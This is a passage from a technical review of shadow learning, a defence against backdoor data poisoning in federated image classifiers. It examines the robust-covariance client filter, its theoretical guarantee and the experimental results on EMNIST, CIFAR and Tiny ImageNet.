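A server that has only a list of candidate target classes can run a separate filter for each one. Each client sends one averaged activation per candidate class. For each class, the server trains a separate shadow model using the clients that pass that class's filter. After a trial period, it keeps only the most suspicious classes.

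To compare classes, Wang and colleagues use the QUE ratio

γ = Q₁ / Q₂,

where Q₁ is the mean QUE score of the clients above the threshold and Q₂ is the mean score of those below it. Poisoned clients have unusual averages for the target class but ordinary ones for the other classes, where their data are clean. The ratio should therefore usually be highest for the target class.

The ratio is well above 1 even for a clean class, because the clients above the threshold are by definition those with the highest scores. In the earlier example with ten poisoned images out of ten and no differences between honest clients, the filter rejects 45 percent of the clients if 30 percent are poisoned, as in Wang and colleagues' test of this procedure. If only the top direction counts and the whitening is perfect, then for a clean class, clients above the threshold have a mean score of about 2.0 and those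 below it about 0.18, a ratio of 11. For the target class, the means are about 62 and 0.42, a ratio of nearly 150. A ratio of 11 therefore isn't evidence of an attack, and the server has to compare the classes with each other.

Wang and colleagues average the ratio over the first 50 rounds of shadow training and keep the top fifth of the candidate classes, rounded up. With ten candidates, two remain. When the backbone assigns an input to one of the remaining classes, the shadow model for that class makes the final decision.

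Keeping two classes is safer than SPECTRE's rule, which picks the single class with the highest mean QUE score. A true target with the second-highest ratio still gets a shadow model. But the procedure keeps the top fifth of the candidates even when there is no attack, and with ten candidates it would miss at least one target if attackers aimed at three classes at once. The procedure also needs much more communication and computation when there are many classes. With 100 candidates, each client would send 100 averages, and the server would train 100 shadow models for 50 rounds and 20 of them for longer.

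### What the server has to take on trust

All of this depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker's clients, though free to work together and to change their data in every round, compute and report honestly. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, distinguish four kinds of attack by how much control the attacker needs:

- In static data poisoning, malicious clients alter their data before training begins.
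- In adaptive data poisoning, they can alter the data in each round after seeing the current model.
- In update poisoning, they can replace the local training with any procedure and send whatever update they want.
- In a Byzantine attack, they can also break the rules of the protocol that combines the updates.

Wang and colleagues allow the first two. They cite a paper by Pillutla and colleagues as an example of earlier work with the same model, but it also allows update poisoning. Pillutla and colleagues' defence replaces the mean of the updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The median limits how far a minority of updates can move the result, whatever those updates contain and however the clients produced them.

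The activation filter can't offer the same protection because it checks a client's averaged activations, not the update that the client sends separately. A client that ignores the protocol could pass the filter with the real average activations of ten clean 1s and send an update trained on ten triggered 7s. The trusted hardware that Wang and colleagues suggest would therefore have to ensure that the client uses the same data for both computations.

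A poisoned client may be able to avoid detection even if it computes everything honestly. It has a copy of the backbone, so it can calculate any image's activation before deciding whether to include the image. It could add images labelled "1" whose activations lie on the opposite side of the clean mean from the poison, until its average looks normal. Few natural images may have activations far enough from the mean, but the threat model also permits artificial images.

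In *Defending the Edge* (2025), the server runs each client's submitted model on a small dataset of its own and computes the activations itself, so it doesn't rely on the clients' reports.

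## What has been proved about the client filter?

Wang and colleagues proved that the filter lets through very few poisoned clients if all clients compute and report honestly, the activations follow normal distributions, and a round contains enough clients. They describe this as the first theoretical justification for any backdoor defence based on robust covariance estimation, including SPECTRE on a central dataset.

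### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The theorem treats each client's averaged activation as a random point with d coordinates. With probability 1−α, the point comes from a normal distribution of clean clients, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. With probability α, it comes from a normal distribution of poisoned clients, with mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. The separation Δ is μ_p − μ_c, and its length after whitening with the clean covariance is

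ρ = |Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ|.

The theorem then needs three conditions:

- Poisoned clients vary less than clean ones. After whitening, clean clients have variance 1 in every direction, and poisoned clients have variance at most ξ, where ξ is below 1.
- The groups are far enough apart, with ρ ≥ c_m √(log(1/α) + ξ).
- The round has on the order of d²/α³ clients, ignoring logarithmic factors, and α is below some fixed limit.

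Here m is any positive whole number, and c_m is a constant that depends only on m. If the conditions hold, then with probability at least 9/10 the poisoned fraction among the clients that pass the filter is at most

c′_m α^m,

where c′_m is another constant. For m = 3 and α = 0.15, α^m is 0.34 percent. A larger m gives a stronger result but requires a larger separation. The paper doesn't give values for the constants.

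The required separation grows slowly as the poison gets rarer. If ξ is close to 1, the square root is 1.7 at α = 0.15 and 2.8 at α = 0.001. The distance in Tran and colleagues' lemma grows much faster, in proportion to 1/√ε.

### First step: the top direction points at the poison

By the mixture formula, the covariance of all the clients after perfect whitening is

(1−α)I + αΣ̃_p + α(1−α)Δ̃Δ̃ᵀ,

where the tildes mark whitened quantities. The first term is the same in every direction, so it has no effect on which direction comes out on top. The second adds at most αξ to the variance in any direction. The third adds α(1−α)ρ² along the line between the two means.

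Whitening is imperfect in practice because the server has to estimate the clean covariance from poisoned data. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the relative error of that estimate by a multiple of α log(1/α). The total unwanted variation is therefore at most a multiple of α(log(1/α) + ξ), while the signal is α(1−α)ρ². Both contain a factor of α, which cancels when we compare them. Having fewer poisoned clients weakens the signal, but it also reduces the error in the covariance estimate. Without whitening, the clean variation stays the same size even when there are few poisoned clients, which is why the older lemma needs so much more distance.

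The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 turns this comparison into an angle. It limits how far the top direction of a matrix can rotate when the matrix changes slightly. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds the second largest by g, and the change alters the variance in any direction by at most e, then the sine of the angle between the old and new top directions is at most 2e/g. Wang and colleagues use an older form and conclude that the angle θ between the top direction v and the whitened separation Δ̃ satisfies

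sin θ ≤ c (log(1/α) + ξ)/ρ²

for some constant c. Doubling the separation reduces this bound to a quarter.

### Second step: few poisoned clients score below the threshold

The proof uses the QUE score with β = ∞, so a client's score is its squared position along v. The filter rejects the fraction 1.5α of clients with the highest scores. Clean clients make up 0.5α of this fraction if all the poisoned clients are rejected, and all 1.5α if none are. For α = 0.05, the threshold is therefore between about 1.8 and 2.2 clean standard deviations from the clean mean.

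The poisoned clients are centred at v·Δ̃, which is close to ρ if v points in the right direction. A poisoned client passes only if it falls far enough below that centre to be under the threshold. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), so if x is a multiple of √log(1/α), the probability of passing is roughly a power of α. A larger multiple gives a larger exponent, which is where α^m comes from.

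The table illustrates both steps for α = 0.05 when poisoned clients are almost as spread out as clean ones. The calculation assumes that imperfect whitening changes the variance in any direction by at most 0.15, which is α log(1/α) with the constant set to 1, and otherwise ignores sampling error.

| Separation ρ | Angle between v and Δ̃, at most | Poisoned clients that pass, at most | Poisoned fraction after filtering, at most |
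|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45° | 54% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 23° | 7.6% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 15° | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| 6 | 10° | 0.01% | 0.0007% |

For comparison, α² is 0.25 percent and α⁴ is 0.0006 percent, so increasing the separation from 4 to 6 improves the result from somewhat worse than α² to about α⁴.

The published proof has some small mistakes here. Its second lemma bounds a fraction of clients by an expression that includes the number of clients. That factor must be a mistake, since it would make the bound useless in a large round, and the derivation supports the bound without it. The proof also takes the estimated clean mean to be accurate to within a multiple of α/d along v, but the theorem it relies on gives only α√log(1/α). This larger error is still small compared with the threshold, so the conclusion still holds.

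### Why ordinary whitening isn't enough

Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which simpler filters make the result worse. The clean clients vary a lot in every direction except one, and the poisoned clients are all at a single point along that direction.

The earlier example with clean variances of 25 and 0.25 and a separation of 4 along the second axis becomes such a case if the poisoned points have no spread. Without whitening, the top direction is the first axis. All the poisoned clients lie exactly in the middle of that axis, so they have the lowest possible scores, and the filter rejects only clean clients. The poisoned fraction rises from α to α/(1−1.5α), for example from 15 to 19 percent. If α is 40 percent or more, the filter rejects every clean client.

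Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all clients fails too, because the top direction is then effectively random. With 32 dimensions and 5 percent of clients poisoned, the poisoned clients are 3.8 from the mean after this whitening. A random direction typically captures 1/√32 of that distance, or about 0.7, well below the threshold.

Robust whitening still exposes the poison in this example. The example proves that simpler filters can fail under the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't prove that they usually do. In SPECTRE's tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary whitening often caught much of the poison, though less than robust whitening did.

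### 300,000 clients against 50

The theorem needs far more clients than the experiments had. The filter keeps 32 dimensions, so for α = 0.15 the formula d²/α³ gives

32²/0.15³ ≈ 303,000 clients,

before constants and logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues had 50 clients in each round. Their whole EMNIST dataset has 3,383 users, and they divided CIFAR-10 among 500. Even with a single dimension, the formula would give about 300.

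The gap is wider when poison is rarer. At α = 0.03, the formula gives 38 million clients, because detecting a much weaker signal takes a more accurate covariance estimate. Pooling averages across rounds would help a large phone network. With 5,000 phones per round, collecting 303,000 averages would take about 61 rounds, if the model barely changed in that time and each round brought new phones.

The estimator may need far less data in practice than in theory. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it successfully on artificial data with only 0.5d/ε² points. For 32 dimensions and 5 percent outliers, that is 6,400 points, and extending the rule to 15 percent outliers would give about 700. Both figures are well above 50. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the d² from the theoretical requirement, since *SPECTRE* cites a lower bound suggesting that no fast method can estimate a covariance robustly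 with far fewer points.

The theorem explains why robust whitening can expose poison that the plain top direction misses, and why the required separation depends only weakly on the amount of poison. It doesn't guarantee that the filter works with 50 clients, so experiments have to justify using it at that size.

### Differences between the proof and the real filter

The experiments use β = 4 instead of β = ∞, and they project the activations to 32 dimensions before whitening, a step the proof leaves out. Wang and colleagues say the projection saves computation and matters less for performance, but it can discard the poison's signal.

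The paper's counterexample can be extended to the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, with a clean variance of 25 in every direction except the one that contains the poison. That direction then has the smallest variance, so projecting onto the top 32 directions removes it. After the projection, the poisoned clients lie in the middle of the clean ones, and robust whitening can't separate them. Applying the theorem without the projection would avoid this, but the formula would then require about 78 million clients at α = 0.15.

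The guarantee also allows the filter to fail one time in ten. Since the server stores the result of each calibration, a failure could affect every round until the next calibration. If ten calibrations each succeed independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent.

### An attacker who doesn't follow a normal distribution

The theorem covers far fewer attacks than the threat model allows, because it assumes that every poisoned client's average comes from the same normal distribution. The covariance estimate from Diakonikolas and colleagues can withstand an adversary who inspects the clean points and then replaces some of them with arbitrary ones, but the rest of the proof requires the poisoned averages to be concentrated around one point.

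An attacker can break this condition by poisoning some clients more heavily than others. In the earlier illustration with ten images per client, a fully poisoned client was 9.5 standard deviations from the clean mean, and a client with two poisoned images was 1.9 away. If the poisoned clients are split evenly between these two kinds, their variance along Δ is more than 14 times that of the clean clients, but the theorem requires it to be smaller. The filter would probably still catch the heavily poisoned clients but could miss many of the others.

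### Early stopping and the poison that remains

Because the filter lets some poison through, Wang and colleagues add a corollary about what a model learns from the remaining poison. They rely on early stopping, which means ending training before the model has fitted all its training labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that certain networks fit the correct labels first, while their weights are still near their random starting values. The weights have to move much further to fit the wrong labels. In one of their experiments, they randomly corrupted half the labels in a set of handwritten digits, and a network stopped early still classified nearly all the training images correctly.

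The corollary concludes that an early-stopped network classifies both clean and triggered inputs correctly, with high probability, if

α ≤ 1/(4(L−1)),

where L is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 2.8 percent, and for 100 classes it is 0.25 percent. This is why the filter and early stopping work well together in theory. With α = 0.15 and m = 3, the filter brings the poisoned fraction below 2.8 percent if the constant c′_m is no larger than about 8.

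The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. The inputs must form tight clusters, each belonging to one class, and training must stop after a number of steps that depends on how the clusters are arranged. ResNet-18 is a much deeper network, and Wang and colleagues stop training it when its accuracy on the target class levels off.

The theorem of Li and colleagues also limits the share of wrong labels within each cluster, while the corollary limits only the overall share. The difference matters because a backdoor can put all its wrong labels in one cluster. For example, if triggered 7s labelled "1" make up 2.8 percent of a ten-class dataset, and all the 7s form one cluster, about 22 percent of the labels in that cluster are wrong.

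The EMNIST experiments happen to avoid this problem if α is the fraction of poisoned clients. Each poisoned client has ten triggered 7s and ten clean ones, and every other client has ten clean 7s. The share of 7s with the wrong label is therefore α/(1+α), which is 2.7 percent when α is 2.8 percent.

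## Does filtering clients this way keep the backdoor out?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the filter alone didn't keep the backdoor out over a long training run. It worked much better when the server used it to train a second model and stopped that model's training early. This protection weakened when the target class became rare, and most of it disappeared when clients with different data averaged activations over all their images instead of just those from one class.

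### The test setup

Wang and colleagues used four sets of images and planted a different false label in each:

| Dataset | Clients | Images per client | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 3,383 | about 100 | 7s labelled "1" |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 500 | 100 | horses labelled "automobile" |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 100 | 500 | roses labelled "dolphin" |
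| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 100 | 1,000 | bees labelled "cat" |

The server draws 50 clients at random in each round. On every dataset, each malicious client has ten poisoned images, marked with the same black square as on EMNIST. A small convolutional network classifies the digits, and a ResNet-18 classifies the photographs. In the main tests, Wang and colleagues shuffle all the images before dividing them among the clients, so every honest client has roughly the same mix of classes.

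These conditions favour a filter based on averages. On EMNIST, a malicious client's average for the digit 1 comes entirely from poisoned images. An honest CIFAR-10 client has about ten images of each class, so even if a malicious client keeps its real automobile images, half the images in its average are poisoned. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, an honest client has about five images per class, and the poisoned share is at least about two thirds. None of these main tests includes an attacker who hides a few poisoned images among many clean ones of the target class.

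### Backdoor leakage

A filter that catches most poisoned clients in one round can still fail over a long training run, because it has to work in every round. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. Suppose 15 percent of the 50 clients are poisoned and the filter rejects nine out of ten of them. On average, 0.75 poisoned clients still get through per round, which adds up to 900 over 1,200 rounds. Honest clients do little to undo the backdoor, because none of their images has the black square, so their updates never train the model to classify a 7 with the square as a 7.

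Stopping after a few hundred rounds would limit the leakage, but many federated models have to keep training because their users' data keep changing.

Wang and colleagues trained for 12,000 rounds under each of the existing defences, with 3 percent of clients poisoned. Attack success eventually approached 100 percent on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, 85 percent on CIFAR-100 and 70 percent on Tiny ImageNet. On EMNIST, SPECTRE slowed the backdoor more than the other defences did, but didn't prevent it.

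With 15 percent poisoned, 1,200 rounds were enough. The table shows attack success at the end:

| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to updates | 100% | 92.1% | 86.9% | 70.8% |
| Geometric median of updates | 100% | 93.5% | 86.4% | 71.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 92.5% | 85.8% | 68.4% |
| FLAME | 100% | 93.3% | 83.6% | 67.7% |
| CRFL | 98.7% | 88.4% | 81.4% | 63.6% |
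| G-SPECTRE | 99.5% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 64.2% |
| R-SPECTRE | 99.0% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 55.2% |
| Shadow learning | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

Multi-Krum keeps only the updates that lie close to most of their neighbours. FLAME groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. CRFL also limits the size of updates and adds noise, then combines the predictions of 500 noisy copies of the model. R-SPECTRE, the filter without a second model, did better than the other existing defences on all three sets of photographs, but the backdoor still worked three times out of four on CIFAR-10.

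Tran and colleagues' retraining tests showed that a few missed poisoned samples don't always plant a backdoor. The outcome depends on how much poison gets through, but Wang and colleagues report only how the finished models behaved, not how many poisoned clients their filter rejected or missed in any test.

### How shadow learning works

Shadow learning combines the backdoored backbone with a shadow model trained only on clients that pass the filter. Once the backbone has converged on the target class, the shadow model starts training from random weights, and the server stops that training early.

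The server classifies a new input as follows:

1. The backbone makes a prediction.
2. If the prediction is any class other than the target class, it is final.
3. If the prediction is the target class, the shadow model classifies the input again, and its prediction is final.

For example, the backbone classifies a 7 with the black square as a 1, so the image goes to the shadow model. If the shadow model hasn't learned the trigger, it classifies the image as a 7. A real 1 also goes to the shadow model, which should classify it as a 1. An ordinary 7 normally doesn't reach the shadow model. The attack succeeds only if both models assign the triggered image to the target class.

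This arrangement also protects accuracy on clean images. The shadow model trains for a short time on fewer clients, so it will probably be less accurate than the backbone, but its mistakes affect only inputs that the backbone assigns to the target class. If a tenth of all test images are 1s and the shadow model gets 5 percent of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by about half a percentage point.

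### Why the shadow model needs both the filter and early stopping

Early stopping works only if the model learns its main task before it learns the backdoor. On EMNIST with 3 percent of clients poisoned, the model reached 99 percent accuracy while attack success was still at most 1 percent. With 25 percent poisoned, it learned the backdoor faster than it learned to recognise digits. Other researchers had reported that networks learn backdoors first, but these results suggest that the order depends on the amount of poison. The filter therefore has to catch enough poisoned clients for early stopping to work, though it can miss some.

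In a real deployment, the server doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure attack success and stop training when it starts to rise. Instead, the clients that passed the filter report the shadow model's accuracy on their own images of the target class. The server drops the lowest fraction ᾱ of these accuracies and averages the rest. Training stops when this average changes by less than 0.05 percentage points from one round to the next.

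Dropping the lowest figures makes sense because any poisoned client that got past the filter is likely to have reported one of them. As long as the shadow model correctly classifies triggered 7s as 7s, a client that labels them "1" will report very low accuracy. If the server included those figures, it might keep training until the model had learned the trigger.

Because the shadow model stops learning, it becomes outdated when the clients' data change. When a shift in the backbone's accuracy requires recalibrating the filter, the server also discards the shadow model and trains another once the backbone has settled. Wang and colleagues don't say which model should check the target class in the meantime, though the old shadow model seems an obvious choice. Training a shadow model also roughly doubles the work for clients that pass the filter, since they must compute and send updates for two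 models.

### Results when clients are alike

Shadow learning reduced attack success far more than any other defence in the table. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against shadow learning and 75.8 percent of the time against R-SPECTRE. With 3 percent of clients poisoned and 12,000 rounds of training, attack success against shadow learning was 0.1 percent on EMNIST, 0.9 percent on CIFAR-10, 2.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 percent on Tiny ImageNet.

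The protection was weaker when the attacker controlled more clients. At α = 0.45, attack success was 5.0 percent on EMNIST, 18.7 percent on CIFAR-10, 22.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and 15.2 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on the photograph datasets to slower learning, which makes early stopping less effective. The filter may also be less accurate at this α because few clean averages remain for the covariance estimate.

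On EMNIST, accuracy on clean digits stayed above 99.5 percent. The tables for the photographs give only attack success. This omission is significant because learning to classify photographs takes longer than learning to classify digits, so stopping early could reduce accuracy on the target class more than it does for digits.

The comparison with other defences is also somewhat uneven, because shadow learning includes early stopping and the others in the table ran for all 1,200 rounds. Wang and colleagues tried adding early stopping to some of them on EMNIST. At α = 0.45, R-SPECTRE with early stopping balanced high accuracy and low attack success well, though not as well as shadow learning. Early stopping did much worse alone or with the geometric median. When the data don't change, the filter and early stopping seem to provide most of the protection, with the backbone adding a smaller improvement.

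The shape of the trigger made little difference. Wang and colleagues replaced the square with each of three other triggers, a diagonal line, 25 randomly chosen pixels and a wave pattern across the whole image. At α = 0.15, attack success on EMNIST was 1.3 percent for the diagonal and zero for the other two. At α = 0.45, it was between 5 and 6 percent for all three, close to the 5.0 percent for the square.

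### When the clients' data change

Wang and colleagues tested shadow learning on changing data by altering the mix of digits every 400 rounds, with 15 percent of clients poisoned. The first change cut each client's supply of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s from ten images to one. Shadow learning still reached 99.7 percent accuracy and held attack success to 1.0 percent.

Two simpler versions of the method did considerably worse. One retrained a single model from scratch every 400 rounds and applied R-SPECTRE filtering in every round, including the early ones, when the model has barely learned to distinguish the digits and its activations give little indication of which clients are poisoned. The other trained a backbone and a shadow model as usual but used only the shadow model for predictions. The shadow model had seen too few examples of the scarce digits to recognise them well, whereas the backbone had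 learned them from earlier rounds. The backbone is therefore more useful when the data change than in the tests with fixed data.

Shadow learning did much worse when the target class itself became rare. In two later phases, honest clients lost most of their 0s and 1s, while each malicious client kept its ten poisoned images:

| Images of 1 per honest client | Poisoned share of images labelled "1" | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Attack success with earlier stopping |
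|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 99.4% | 14.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 64% | 99.4% | 74.6% | 33.8% |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues stopped the shadow model once its accuracy changed by less than 0.5 percentage points between rounds, instead of 0.05. Accuracy on clean images fell to 98.3 percent in both phases. This setting would be hard to choose in practice, because a server can't measure attack success without the trigger.

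Rare classes are probably difficult for two reasons. First, an honest client's average is less reliable when it covers fewer images. In the earlier illustration, a fully poisoned client stands out by 9.5 standard deviations when each honest client's average covers ten images, but by only 3 when it covers one.

Each missed client also does more damage. If 38 honest clients and one poisoned client pass the filter, the poisoned client is less than 3 percent of the group but holds ten of the 48 images labelled "1", or 21 percent. The share of poisoned images affects the shadow model, and the filter limits that share only indirectly, by removing poisoned clients.

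Wang and colleagues say that, in practice, malicious clients' data would rarely stay fixed while other clients' data change. But malicious clients choose their own data, and an attacker has good reason to keep the poisoned images when real examples become scarce. The attacker could also choose a class that is rare from the start.

### What each client has to send

All of the results so far come from the standard filter. Wang and colleagues also tested the sample-level version, which uses individual activations, and the user-level version, which averages over all of a client's images. The table compares attack success on EMNIST at α = 0.15:

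| What each client sends | Clients alike | Clients divided by writer | Four classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of each target-class image | not reported | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Average over target-class images | 0.7% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Average over all images | 2.2% | 57.2% | 67.6% |

The middle column uses EMNIST's original division, in which each client has one person's handwriting and its own mix of digits. Individual activations gave the lowest attack success, but averages over the target class were nearly as good. Most of the rates in the last column are multiples of 1/299, so the test probably used 299 triggered images. The difference between 1.3 and 3.3 percent would then be only six images (four compared with ten), and the table gives no margins of error.

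The average over all images worked well when clients were alike but failed when they differed, probably because differences in their mix of digits hid the poison. Wang and colleagues also tested mixtures of shuffled data and data with only four classes per client. Attack success with this version rose steadily as the share of shuffled data fell:

| Share of four-class data | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
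|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2.2% | 3.3% | 9.7% | 25.1% | 48.2% | 67.6% |

The paper defines this scale in reverse, but the values at the two ends match those for clients that are alike and for clients with four classes each.

Averages over the target class worked much better on the data divided by writer, even with more poisoned clients. At α = 0.45, attack success was 11.1 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for individual activations and 73.6 percent for averages over all images. Under R-SPECTRE without a shadow model, attack success had already reached 99.7 percent at α = 0.15.

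The test with four classes per client is harder to interpret. Only about 40 percent of honest clients would have any 1s. With 50 clients and α = 0.45, about 11 honest clients could send an average for that digit, compared with 22 or 23 poisoned ones. Robust estimation needs most of the averages to be clean, yet attack success was only 13 percent. Wang and colleagues don't explain how the server treats clients without any 1s, so it's unclear whether the filter or early stopping caused this.

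The same test includes some diluted averages. Malicious clients receive ten poisoned images in addition to their normal data, so about 40 percent of them should also have 25 real 1s. For those clients, poisoned images make up 10 of the 35 images averaged, or 29 percent. The low attack success at α = 0.15 suggests that shadow learning can tolerate some such clients, but the test doesn't show what would happen if all malicious clients diluted their averages.

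*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning with dissimilar clients, recommends filtering more cautiously against backdoors when clients' data differ, because honest clients can then look anomalous. It adds that when the differences are strong, filtering may require a trusted signal, such as a validation set held by the server. Shadow learning has no such signal, and its calibration round rejects a fixed number of clients, however much the honest ones differ.

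### What the server could learn about the clients

The three versions of the filter also reveal different amounts about clients' data, with individual activations revealing the most. In split learning, each client runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting activations to the server. *FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the server could reconstruct images from these activations. The reconstructions scored 32 to 39 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, which corresponds to a typical error of only 1 to 2.5 percent of the brightness range.

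The activations in the client filter would probably be harder to turn back into images, because they come from the last hidden layer, which usually keeps less visual detail than the earlier layers that split learning exposes. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) makes a related argument for a defence in which clients send activations of individual images from CLIP, a large pretrained model. The paper argues that these activations are less likely to leak private information because CLIP stays frozen and was not trained to preserve the details of particular images, but it acknowledges that attacks for extracting data are still developing.

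Averages over a class appear to reveal much less. In *PROTEAN* (2025), a federated system for detecting network intrusions, clients share the average activation for each type of intrusion. An attacker who searched for inputs that produce a given average could recover only the average profile of that type, not individual records, and adding noise made that profile less accurate. These were records of network traffic, though, and an average of photographs might leak different information.

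*Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) describes a similar test with images. Its clients send a statistical summary of the activations in each class. Trying to reconstruct an image from a point drawn from that summary produced only shapeless noise, though a better attack might succeed. In *FedHide* (2024), clients send altered versions of the vectors that represent their classes, because the true vectors leak information. This reduced the leakage with little loss of accuracy, but altering the averages could also make poisoned clients harder to detect.

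In the last phase of the test with changing data, each honest client had only one image of a 1, so averaging hid nothing about that image. The filter therefore gives the least privacy in the same situation where it gives the least protection against the backdoor.

Repeated averages can also expose a single image. Suppose a hospital sends the average a of ten scans in one round, then adds a scan and sends the new average b. If the backbone has barely changed, the server can recover the new scan's activation as 11b − 10a. To do this, the server has to know the number of scans and that both averages came from the same hospital. This is plausible in a small federation with permanent members but less so on a large phone network.

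Averaging over all images hides a single image better, because the average usually includes more images. It also doesn't directly reveal whether a client has any images of the target class. But the experiments suggest that this version is a poor defence unless clients have very similar data.

### Adding noise

Clients can protect their data further by adding random noise to what they send. Wang and colleagues tested this on EMNIST by adding independent, normally distributed noise to every coordinate of both the gradients and the averaged activations:

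| Variance of the noise | Accuracy, α = 0.15 | Attack success, α = 0.15 | Accuracy, α = 0.45 | Attack success, α = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 87.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.0% |

Attack success fell as the noise increased, even though noise might be expected to make poisoned clients harder to find. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model learn the backdoor more slowly, so early stopping is more effective. The table doesn't show how many poisoned clients the filter caught, so the filter may still have become less accurate. A noise variance of 0.01 looks like a reasonable choice for these digits because it lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

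The test doesn't show how much privacy the noise provides. Wang and colleagues compare their procedure to differentially private training, which limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the results. Guaranteeing that limit requires a cap on how much one person's data can change a message and enough noise to hide a change of that size. The description of the test includes neither a cap nor a privacy guarantee.

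Noise would at least make it harder to recover a single scan from two averages. Computing 11b − 10a multiplies the noise in the first average by 10 and the noise in the second by 11, so the result has about 15 times as much noise as either average.

### Secure aggregation

The filter doesn't work with plain secure aggregation, because the server has to see each client's averaged activation. Wang and colleagues say this in their appendix, although they suggest in the main text that shadow learning could be adapted to secure aggregation with tools like those of Pillutla and colleagues.

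Both statements can be true because shadow learning doesn't depend on a particular filter. The server could replace SPECTRE with the geometric median, which Pillutla and colleagues compute through a series of secure sums. But this would probably weaken the defence, since the geometric median with early stopping did badly at α = 0.45.

The server could also use secure aggregation only for the updates, though Wang and colleagues don't test this. The filter doesn't use the updates, so the server could collect the averages individually, decide which clients pass, and then receive only the sum of those clients' updates to the shadow model. For the backbone, it needs only the sum over all clients. The server would still receive each client's averaged activation and reported accuracy on the target class, but not its update, which usually contains far more information.

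### When the server doesn't know the target class

In most of these experiments, the server is given the attacker's target class. Wang and colleagues also ran tests that instead gave it a list of 2 to 10 candidate digits, with 30 percent of clients poisoned, and repeated each test 20 times. Keeping the most suspicious fifth of the candidates left one digit from lists of up to five and two from longer lists.

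The server kept the true target class in every run with up to nine candidate digits, and average attack success was close to zero. When all ten digits were candidates, it sometimes dropped the true target class, and attack success rose.

It isn't obvious why a tenth candidate should make a difference, since the server also keeps two digits when the list has nine. Chance may be part of the explanation. If the procedure failed 5 percent of the time, all 20 runs would still succeed 36 percent of the time. Even with a 14 percent failure rate, all 20 would succeed about 5 percent of the time. The method usually finds the target among ten digits, but these results don't establish how well it would work with 100 or 200 classes.

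This version also reveals more about the clients, since the separate averages show the server which of the candidate classes each client has.

### Replications and later uses

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have replicated these experiments independently, and no later work appears to apply the same filter to other data. The evidence that shadow learning works therefore comes from one team's tests on small images. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to repeating the tests, because Wang and colleagues needed only about 1,000 CPU-core hours for all the defences together. *BackFed* (2025), a standardised set of tests for backdoor attacks in federated learning, could be a convenient starting point.

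Khan and colleagues proposed a defence that also looks for poisoned clients in activation space, but its server receives activations of individual images and uses a detector trained in advance on examples of clean and triggered images. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether class averages are enough to find poisoned clients.

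## How else has the idea been adapted to federated learning?

Wang and colleagues' filter depends on activation averages that clients compute and report themselves. Most other federated defences of this kind avoid this problem by examining something the server receives anyway, either the client's update or the model it produces. Some look for clients that differ greatly from the rest, while several recent ones look for clients that are suspiciously alike.

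### Unusual updates

The output layer is a natural place to look for poisoned clients because it has a separate row of weights for each class. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) studied label flipping, an attack without a trigger in which malicious clients relabel their images of one class as another. The share of that class that the model recognised fell by about 10 percent when 4 percent of clients did this, and by about 20 percent when 10 percent did. The paper proposes a defence that takes the row for a suspected class from each client's update, reduces these rows to their leading principal components, and looks for a separate group of clients.

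That row is closely related to an averaged activation. Suppose an example has activation a, and the model gives it a probability p of being a yield sign. One training step changes the "yield" weights by an amount proportional to

(1 − p)a if the example's label is "yield", and −pa if it is anything else.

The total change from the client's examples labelled "yield" is a weighted sum of their activations, with the largest weights on the examples that the model gets most wrong.

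This helps the defender at the start of an attack. Suppose a client has 90 real yield signs, for which p is 0.99, and ten stop signs with the white square, for which p is 0.01. The real signs have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the poisoned ones 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the poison makes up 92 percent of the weighted sum, compared with 10 percent of an ordinary average. Once the model has learned the backdoor and p is 0.99 for the poisoned images too, their share drops to 10 percent and the whole sum becomes small. The filter on averaged activations, by contrast, works only after the backbone has learned the trigger. The formula is only approximate because clients usually take many training steps per round, but it may help explain why G-SPECTRE did worse than R-SPECTRE over long training runs.

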